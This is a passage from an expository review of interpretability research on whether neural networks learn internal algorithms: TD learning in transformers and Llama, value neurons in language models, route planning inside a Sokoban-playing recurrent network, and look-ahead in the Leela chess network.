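Their proof that the estimates converge requires each state to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on columns for that same state, which is 95 per cent when γ is 0.9. The construction never chooses an action. Liang and Lai give weights that let linear attention carry out one update of SARSA or actor-critic, two standard algorithms that improve an agent's choices as well as its estimates.

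A network can make more updates than it has layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, by Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), proves that a single linear layer can repeat the TD update if it appends each new estimate to its input and runs again. A language model that writes out its reasoning has a similar loop, but it appends words rather than columns of numbers.

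### Does training find these weights?

*Beyond Linear Attention* also shows that its hand-set weights come arbitrarily close to minimizing a particular training loss, given a long enough record and then a deep enough network. The weights are therefore among the best solutions, but this doesn't show that gradient descent would reach them. The loss is based on the TD error of the network's final estimates, so the designers supply the TD rule outside the network, though they don't require the network to use it internally.

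Xie and colleagues then trained a small network that applied the same layer three times, using 3,000 randomly generated tasks. The trained weights had the predicted pattern, with plus signs for the reward and the next state's value and a minus sign for the current value. Attention also concentrated on matching states. This is good evidence that training can find the algorithm, but the researchers made it easier to find by laying out the input in convenient columns and restricting the weights so that the network couldn't overwrite the states or rewards. They also display the weights from the point in training when the resemblance was strongest.

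Liang and Lai prove that, under certain conditions on the tasks, gradient descent converges to weights that carry out the SARSA update if it starts close enough to them. However, their network is trained to copy updates that an ordinary SARSA program has already calculated, so it is less surprising that the network learns to implement SARSA.

### Llama playing for points

A language model is a harder case because nobody arranges its training text into states and rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

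Their first task was a text version of the two-step task with no randomness in the outcomes. The model's first pick, left or right, earned no points but led to an apple or an orange, which determined the points available from a second pick. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers made the picks at random in the first seven so that the model would see a range of results. Llama did clearly better than chance and often found the best route. A version with 8 billion weights stayed at about chance.

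Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with Q-learning, a TD method that keeps a value estimate, Q, for each action in each state. Its TD error uses Q-values instead of state values, and the next state's value is the highest Q among the actions available there. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a version that left out future rewards. A rule that only repeated earlier choices predicted them worse than chance.

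The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers. They calculated the Q-learning error throughout the games and searched for features that rose and fell with it. They included games in which the points or the routes changed halfway, because these changes produce large errors. The best match was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58.

A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation. The comparison was also somewhat biased toward finding a match, because Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the last four steps, and they chose four partly because it matched the activations well.

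The interventions are more persuasive. When the researchers switched off this feature before each pick, Llama scored worse and its picks looked less like Q-learning. Forcing the feature to a negative value also weakened the traces of Q-values and TD errors in later layers. As a control, they switched off the feature least correlated with the TD error in the same layer, and this didn't make the picks less like Q-learning. But that feature may have had little to do with the game, so a feature that tracked only the latest number of points would have been a tougher comparison.

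### Watching another learner

In the second task, Llama read a record of a Q-learning program navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted the program's moves. The program gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other step. Llama's predictions improved as the record got longer. They were worse when the researchers kept the same moves but made the rewards random, so Llama was using the rewards and not just the pattern of moves.

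Some of Llama's features in this task had correlations of at least 0.75 with the Q-learning program's TD errors. Switching off four of them, each in a different layer, made Llama's predictions much worse, while switching off weakly correlated features in the same layers made little difference. However, keeping track of a Q-learning program's errors is useful for predicting it, so Llama may have been representing the program's learning rather than learning by the same method itself.

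The third task had no rewards or choices. The researchers arranged 15 words into a hidden network of three groups, in which each word had four neighbours. They gave Llama a long list of words, made by moving at random from neighbour to neighbour, and asked it to predict the next word. Llama reached 24.3 per cent accuracy, where the best possible was 25 per cent.

TD learning can predict future visits to states, such as words, instead of rewards. For each word, it estimates how often every other word will appear afterward, giving less weight to later appearances. These estimates are called the successor representation. A simpler learner would only count which word follows which, and its natural error signal is surprise, which is high when an unlikely word appears.

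Llama's features correlated more strongly with the successor representation (0.62) than with the counts (0.49). The difference was much larger for the error signals, where the correlation was 0.60 for TD errors and 0.18 for surprise. Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error reduced accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

This is the best available reply to the objection that a supposed TD feature only tracks surprise. It applies to the word network but not to the two games with points, where the researchers trained separate autoencoders and found different features. When they compared TD errors in those games with errors that ignored future rewards, the errors that ignored future rewards also matched some of the features well.

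Demircan and colleagues studied only one model in detail. They found evidence of quantities that TD learning would need, and evidence that these quantities affect behaviour, but they don't know which circuits compute the errors or change the Q-values.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in animals become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a similar signal in language models answering questions, mostly in mathematics.

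The researchers counted a correct final answer as a reward of 1 and a wrong one as 0. They trained a probe to estimate the expected reward from a layer's activations while the model was writing. The probe learned by reducing its own temporal-difference (TD) errors, so the TD rule in this part of the study belongs to the probe, not the language model.

Next, they removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. With less than 1 per cent of the layer's activations left, it could still predict about as well as before whether the model would get the answer right, even before the model had written anything. Xu and colleagues call the remaining activations value neurons. (Each "neuron" here is one number in the list that passes from layer to layer.)

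The predictions were only moderately good, averaging 0.67 across four models and two tests on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on question length alone scored 0.62, and for one small model they did better than the value neurons on both tests. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question looks. When the researchers applied the method at the end of the answer instead, scores were mostly above 0.8.

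They also set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Without this change, the model solved 75.2 per cent of 500 mathematics problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons (%) | Accuracy without as many random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

The value neurons matter, but these drops are almost too large for the proposed explanation. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve many of the problems. Since accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent, the same activations probably also carry something more basic. Xu and colleagues did test four other kinds of component known for being unusually large or influential, and the most damaging removal, from layer 2, reduced accuracy only to 65.8 per cent. They still list large activations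 as a possible complication. They also thank Nell Watson, who ran an independent replication, for improving their understanding of the results.

### Are they there before reward training?

The 7-billion-weight model had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that training might have created the value neurons. To find out, Xu and colleagues compared the model with the original Qwen model and with another model that a different team had made from the original Qwen by reinforcement learning.

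Overlap is the number of value neurons that two models share divided by the number found in either. For the top 1 per cent, the original model had an overlap of 0.283 with one trained model and 0.290 with the other, so each pair shared about 44 or 45 per cent of their value neurons. Random selection would give about 1 per cent. The locations were also similar across subjects. In a larger Qwen model, the top 1 per cent for school mathematics and for science questions had an overlap above 0.6, or about three-quarters of the neurons.

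This is fairly good evidence that the model contains something related to success before any training on reward. But fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model unchanged, so any prominent activation might stay in the same place, whether or not it represents value.

The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker. Xu and colleagues first picked 50 neurons per layer whose activations were low when the model seemed likely to succeed but failed, and high when it succeeded unexpectedly. In a later version of the study, they trained a second probe to predict TD errors between consecutive paragraphs of an answer. They tried four cut-offs for which errors to include, and even with the best one, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the estimated errors.

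In a 14-billion-weight model, the activation of neuron 1,517 in layer 5 peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake. Removing value neurons from earlier layers changed this pattern much more than removing random neurons did.

The signal can also be used to improve accuracy. The researchers had three models write four continuations at each paragraph break and kept the one that the dopamine probe rated highest. Average accuracy was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random, so the probe's ratings contain some information about whether the reasoning is going well.

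### A value signal is not yet a learner

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the models never receive the reward. The researchers mark each answer after it is finished, so a "reward prediction error" partway through is a change in how likely the answer is to be right. A model can register that change without learning from it. A reinforcement learner would have to use the error to update an estimate, and then use the new estimate in a later choice.

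Other value signals raise the same problem. *The Value Axis*, a 2026 study of the language model Qwen3-8B, finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes text before the model satisfies a criterion from text after it. The direction scored above 0.95, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, for 25 criteria that the researchers hadn't used to find it. It makes phrases such as "go further" and "bonus points" more likely. The direction could represent a general sense of being on the right track, but confidence or encouragement would produce much the same results, and neither requires a rule for learning from error.

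Training on reward can strengthen such a signal without making it a pure measure of value. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined a direction of this kind in Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on mazes. After training, the model's value-related activations contributed far more to predictions of future reward. Their share of the predictive power rose from 0.033 to 0.376 when the text reported the agent's position, and from 0.037 to 0.301 when it reported points. But the signal along the direction still depended on how the text announced an outcome, and a value estimate shouldn't change with wording alone.

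The Llama study comes closer to showing a learner, because the model is given its points and its choices improve over the rounds. But switching off a feature for the whole game can lower the score in many ways, such as by making the model worse at processing the points. A more specific test would raise the feature once, just after a pick, as though that pick had gone better than it did, and then return the feature to normal. If the feature is a TD error that drives learning, Llama should make that pick more often in later rounds, and its estimates for unrelated picks should stay about the same.

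## Can a network trained without a planner learn to plan? The Sokoban evidence

The best evidence for a learned search comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has about 1.3 million weights, far fewer than Llama. In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and has to push every box onto a target square. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved. Researchers often use the game to test planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent.

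Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The researchers didn't give it a model of the game or a planner, but they hoped it might learn to plan anyway, so if it developed a planner, that would not have surprised them.

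Their most reliable design was DRC(3,3), a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each of its three layers stores its memory in 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board. Before each move, the three layers run in order three times, in rounds called ticks. That gives the network nine layers of computation per move, and it keeps its memory from one move to the next.

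### What extra time does

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of levels outside its training set, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent when a level had seven boxes instead of four. After training on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 per cent worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 per cent for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

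To test the effect of extra time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The agent then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy at the research organisation FAR.AI and measured a gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra time seems to have stopped it from scoring an easy point in a way that blocked the rest of the level.

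The FAR.AI copy also learned to give itself extra time. Near the start of a level it would often walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of still steps, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed its original route for 30 steps or more. They then trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller that penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of circling, while their total stalling time stayed about the same.

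Pacing is good evidence that training rewarded the use of extra computation, though a step-by-step heuristic could benefit from extra time too.

### A three-step test for planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained themselves. To test whether it plans, they probed the network for concepts a planner could use, examined how plans take shape, and then altered the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

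Researchers probed the network for two concepts. For every square, one concept records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so a probe can't simply read them from the picture.

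The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the board. Given a square and its eight neighbours, the probes for "the agent will push a box up from here" scored 0.93 on the second layer's activations and 0.40 on the board, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pushes and false alarms. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores "the move in one step's time", "the move in two steps' time" and so on. Probes for those did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a direction for each square rather than as a list of moves.

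Next, they drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, tick by tick. The arrows joined up into routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, a short, impossible route appeared first, and a longer, possible one then replaced it. In another, the agent changed which target it planned to use for a box. When the agent stood still for five steps, the arrows predicted what it later did more accurately. These drawings are the weakest part of the test, because an arrow that appears and then vanishes might be a rejected plan or just a poor first guess.

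The interventions are much stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for an arrow to those at the square where the long route began. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with directions from probes with random weights.

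| Layer | Agent routes, trained probe (%) | Agent routes, random probe (%) | Box routes, trained probe (%) | Box routes, random probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, and the agent produced the rest. That is hard to explain if the arrows are a by-product of some other way of choosing moves. The random probes' results for agent routes had a standard deviation of more than 30 points in every layer, so the exact size of those gaps means little.

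These were simple, hand-made levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on standard hard ones. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Some of the new pushes would have trapped the box, so they also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5 per cent. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the looser count. The plan for the boxes seems to matter more, perhaps because it largely determines where the agent has to walk. It also reaches far ahead, since the box probe could predict at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

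None of this requires the network to compare plans, as a search would. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

### How the network builds a route

Four of the same researchers changed their view after studying the weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 of the network's channels and worked out what most of them do. They found 20 that each track box pushes in one direction, 10 that each track the agent's moves in one direction, and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects (mostly targets), eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no label.

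A path channel for pushing right has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover steps from about ten to fifty. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves it to a short-term one.

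The weights that read the picture start the routes by raising the numbers on a few squares ahead of each box and a few squares leading up to each target. The recurrent weights then extend the routes. If the push-right channel is high on one square, some weights raise it on the square to the right, which continues a route forwards from a box, and others raise it on the square to the left, which continues a route backwards from a target. The weights that start a turn, by raising the channel for a different direction, are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop a route from growing.

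Taufeeque and colleagues compare these weights to a transition model, the part of a planner that predicts where an action leads. The comparison is fair, because the weights reflect the fact that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. But the network has no separate simulator for predicting the result of an arbitrary move.

The weights that extend routes also remove them. When a route runs into a dead end, negative numbers appear at the wall and spread back along the route by the same steps that built it. The route fades until another branch is stronger. In one 20 × 20 level, the route growing back from the target hit a wall, faded as far as an earlier junction and then took the other branch, which led to the box. When the researchers reran this level and forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a path through the wall. In the same test on cases of fading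 from 512 levels, the neighbouring part of the route did not fade in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

### One box with two routes

Suppose a box's target is below it and to the right, and the agent could equally well push the box down and then right, or right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network processed a case like this.

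In the first few ticks, the weights that process the picture start both routes. The square under the box has similar values in the push-down and push-right channels, and other arrows lead back from the target. The recurrent weights extend these pieces and join them at the corners, so the network holds two competing routes for the same box.

The network settles on one route because short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that push-down starts at 0.6 and push-right at 0.5, and that each update doubles a channel's value and subtracts the other's. The values become 0.7 and 0.4, then 1.0 and 0.1, then 1.9 and −0.8. Researchers call the mechanism winner-takes-all because a small lead grows so quickly. In the real network, another function keeps the values within limits. Push-down reinforces itself slightly more than push-right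 does, so it wins the tie during the network's second step. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

To push the box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the agent channels copy the box's route, shifted up by one square, and build a path from the agent to that square. Another group of channels picks out the arrow on the agent's square. A further group spreads that arrow's direction over the whole board, and the output layer reads it as the next move. After each push, the picture-reading weights register the box in its new place and erase the arrow the box has just followed.

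So the network represents alternatives at the same time and chooses between them by comparing numbers. The 2024 search for a value may have failed because no single number represents a whole plan. The strength of a route is spread over all its squares, and each layer has its own version of that strength.

### Testing the account

To find out where the network stores its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the long-term memory of selected channels. At each step, they replaced its contents with what the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The first group is larger, but wiping only 37 path channels, picked at random, still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, as the researchers say, though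 the other channels also contribute.

The 21 unlabelled channels may be part of that contribution. The main text describes them as sometimes important, particularly on harder levels, but a table in the appendix calls them "not very useful". The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason. These gaps are substantial because the known mechanism finds a route for each box separately, while much of the difficulty of Sokoban lies in ordering the pushes and keeping boxes out of each other's way.

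The researchers used larger boards to test their partial explanation of the network. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer walls, but it applies the same weights to every square, so it can run on a board of any size once a small probe replaces its output layer. It solved the winding 20 × 20 level but failed on 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 versions because the numbers along a route faded after 10 to 15 squares. If this fading caused the failures, stronger recurrent weights should help. According to the paper's appendix, multiplying them by 1.2 was enough to solve the 40 × 40 level, while multiplying them by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. A collection of rules tuned to 10 × 10 positions would be unlikely to improve this way.

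The mechanism also recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and an automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each. All four networks had weights for extending routes in both directions, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern.

In the original network, that pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, or about 1 per cent. The parts of this search are probably useful on their own, since a network that only extends straight lines from boxes can solve some easy levels. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that gradient descent might struggle to build a search because its parts would be useless separately.

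### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. As evidence, they cite the internal planning process and its "learned value function", their term for the strengths of the routes in the path channels.

There is good evidence that the network searches, at least when it chooses a route for a single box. Candidate routes coexist in the network, their strengths determine which one survives, and interfering with either the strengths or the competition between routes can change the result. This is narrower than searching through complete solutions to a level, but it is more than look-ahead.

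I find the case for an internal objective much weaker. This version of the game deducts 0.1 points for every step, so a true value function would be at least 0.6 points lower for a route with six extra pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target, and set the network's memory so that each route had two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

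The strength of a route therefore doesn't include its length. The network usually picks short routes because routes grow at a steady pace and a short one tends to connect first, which doesn't require the network to represent distance. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch with the training reward and call it benign. They treat it as a learned value that differs from the reward, but it could equally mean that the path channels don't represent reward at all. The channels do carry one kind of information about outcomes, since a route that hits a wall loses strength, so they partly resemble a value function.

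The targets are the best candidates for an explicit goal, because the network marks them in its channels and builds routes back from them. Researchers can hardly test this by changing the goal, since every Sokoban level has the same one.

Whether the network counts as a mesa-optimizer then depends on how strictly "objective" is defined. The network qualifies if a mechanism that favours routes connecting boxes to targets counts as an objective. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, and nobody has shown that this network has one beyond its markers for the targets. When Taufeeque and colleagues revised the paper, they dropped "learned search" and "value function" from the title, which brought the title closer to what the experiments support.

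### How much the grid helped

Guez and colleagues presented DRC as a general-purpose network with no special structure for planning. It has no built-in search tree or simulator, but it does have exactly the features needed to find a route through a grid by spreading outwards. Its memory has one place for every square, each update passes information to neighbouring squares, and the same rule applies everywhere.

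The original comparisons suggest that the grid-shaped memory made planning easier to learn. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels, while a similar recurrent network with its memory in one flat list solved 74 per cent. A simple flat network gained nothing from extra thinking time. However, a structure that resembles planning isn't enough to produce good play, since two networks that researchers had modelled on planning algorithms solved only 56 and 57 per cent.

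Bush and colleagues varied the design in less detailed experiments. An agent with nine layers and one tick per move solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, and staying still for five steps before its first move let it solve another 5.3 per cent of medium levels. An agent with one layer and nine ticks per move solved 84.9 per cent and gained only 0.8 per cent from waiting. Probes found both planning concepts in each agent, and interventions could redirect them. The network therefore doesn't need several ticks between moves, since it can continue its plan from one move to the next.

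They also examined a ResNet, a deep feed-forward network with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. The probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and those for the agent's moves improved until about the sixteenth. This would fit a network that first works out where the boxes should go and then how to get the agent there. In two of the four levels that they drew out block by block, the network had a workable plan by the tenth block. Changing the planned routes changed the network's behaviour, most reliably when the change was made in the first block.

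Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary. It suggests that plans can form within a single pass, without recurrence. We can learn little from it about the grid's role, because this ResNet also keeps its activations in the shape of the board until its final layers.

Bush and colleagues also tested a DRC(3,3) agent in a different game, Mini PacMan, where it had to eat all the food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chased it. Their probes found little sign that the network represented the agent's whole future route, as it had in Sokoban, but they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. That might be a shorter plan, which would make sense in a game where moving ghosts soon make long plans useless. However, they tried this concept only after others had failed, and they weren't sure whether the network also stored directions. The maze is also a grid,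 like Sokoban, so even a clear result would not show that planning arises in settings without one.

### An agent without a plan to redirect

*Retargeting* a search, as johnswentworth proposed, needs a richer environment with many goals an agent might pursue. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The game seemed likely to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve different goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, trained by model-free reinforcement learning for a billion steps.

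The first approach was to probe the agent's activations for its current goal. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the game's state, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. In Sokoban, by contrast, the activations predicted future moves much better than the board did, and changing them redirected the agent.

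The second approach worked better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, made the original agent as good at the new task as the retrained copy. *Searching for Goals* interprets this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, such as approaching a cow when one is nearby. It reports no sign of long-range reasoning that could be directed at an arbitrary goal.

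The comparison with Sokoban can't isolate the cause, because the game, the network and the training all differ. The probes also tested only for goals that the experimenters had thought of and that the network stored in a linear form. In Craftax, an agent can earn many rewards by reacting well to whatever is nearby, and mistakes are less often permanent. Training may therefore have favored planning less than in Sokoban, where one push into a corner can lose the level.

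## Does a chess network search, or recognise patterns?

Leela, the network inside Leela Chess Zero, has no memory that carries over from one move to the next, unlike the Sokoban agent. Any look-ahead has to happen in the network's single pass through its layers for each position. The version researchers have studied most has 15 layers and about 100 million weights.

### What one pass contains

Leela is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input, much as a language model treats a word. Every square has its own activations, and attention moves information between squares. After the last layer, the network scores each legal move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, then turns the scores into probabilities, called the policy. A separate output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

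The network's layers run once, in a fixed order, and the researchers switched off the full engine's separate search, so none of this is a coded search. A bot that plays without that search, using a slightly smaller network, is rated above 2600 on Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

Leela's training still used a coded tree search, as AlphaZero's did, and the policy was trained to match the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Any look-ahead inside Leela therefore developed because it helped to imitate the results of search, whereas the Sokoban agent learned from reward alone. The designers also supplied some chess knowledge by listing, in the input for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

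### A knight sacrifice

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether future moves affect Leela's choice of move. In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn has to take it. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, so White's rook can go from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. Without the rook move, White would lose the knight for nothing.

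The researchers wanted puzzles like this one, where a simple rule about the current position probably wouldn't be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent, or in which Leela gave any of them less than 50 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, and may not hold for ordinary ones.

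To find where Leela stores the information it needs, the researchers made one small change to each board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They picked changes that made Leela much less likely to choose the winning move but hardly affected the small network's choice, because a shallow rule would probably miss the difference. Then they used activation patching, copying the activations for one square at one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original.

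They measured the damage in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. The key square is the one where the solver's follow-up move will land, which is h4 in the puzzle above. Copying in this square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, the researchers set aside the changed square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up, then took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Copying in that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37.

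The important square also changes across the layers. In the early layers, it is the square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. We would expect this order if the network works out something about the rook move and then uses it to score the knight move.

Part of that transfer goes through a single attention head, L12H12, one of 360 units that move information between squares. One number in this head controls how much information passes from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18, though the effect was smaller in most puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together lowered the log odds much less. It is striking that one number can matter this much, since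 Leela computes about 1.5 million of them for each position.

Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up would achieve. Leela has 29 heads that mostly connect squares a rook's move apart, and similar groups for knights and bishops. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the square where the follow-up lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

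They also trained a probe to predict the landing square of the follow-up move, two turns ahead, from the network's activations. Its accuracy was 92 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

Together, these experiments make a strong case for look-ahead, but the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two moves landed on the same square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles but only 47 per cent of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which would be closer to search.

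### Patterns that include future squares

One critic accepted the measurements but attributed them to complicated patterns Leela has learned, which include information about where pieces will need to go later. A pattern for the knight sacrifice might combine an exposed king, a pawn that has to capture and a rook with a clear path to h4. Corrupting the information about h4 would disrupt that pattern and spoil the knight move, even if the network never worked through the sequence.

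Chess networks do learn tactical patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) examined the features of another chess transformer, Maia-3, and found that many correspond to motifs such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. A fork is visible on the current board, but it matters because of the capture that comes next. Such a pattern therefore contains a little information about the future, and it is hard to say how much a pattern must contain to count as look-ahead.

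The critic argued that unfamiliar positions should help distinguish the two explanations, since a general algorithm should still work on them but learned patterns might not apply. Composed chess problems are a reasonable source of such positions, because people design them to be hard to guess and they often look unlike real games. The critic collected 193,704 of them and, after checking the solutions, kept 1,895 that had only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

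Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It did better overall on longer mates, which should have been harder if it had found the moves by calculating the mate. Its value head should also have predicted a win when it had calculated one, but the average win probability was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved and 30 per cent for those it missed, however long the mate was. When White was far behind in material, the win probability fell to nearly zero even in problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

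This is good evidence that Leela doesn't reliably calculate long mates in one pass. It is weaker evidence about look-ahead over a few moves, because the test required only the first move to be right. The critic suggested that longer problems may have less surprising first moves, since the composer has more moves left for surprises. A member of the look-ahead team replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it had got the first move partly by luck. The team had used the small network to remove puzzles that a player could solve by luck.

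The value head is also an uncertain guide to what the policy has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that its estimate for a position is close to the average over the moves that the network might play there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the policy gives the winning move 40 per cent, that the position after it has a 95 per cent chance of a win, and that every other move leads to a 5 per cent chance. The average is

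0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

An estimate of about 40 per cent is therefore compatible with some look-ahead, but a network that had definitely found a forced mate should be more confident.

The two sides ended with fairly similar views. The critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. The member of the look-ahead team thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

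### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line (the solver's third and fourth). The fifth move's landing square affected Leela's first choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a random network, so seven moves seems to be about the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

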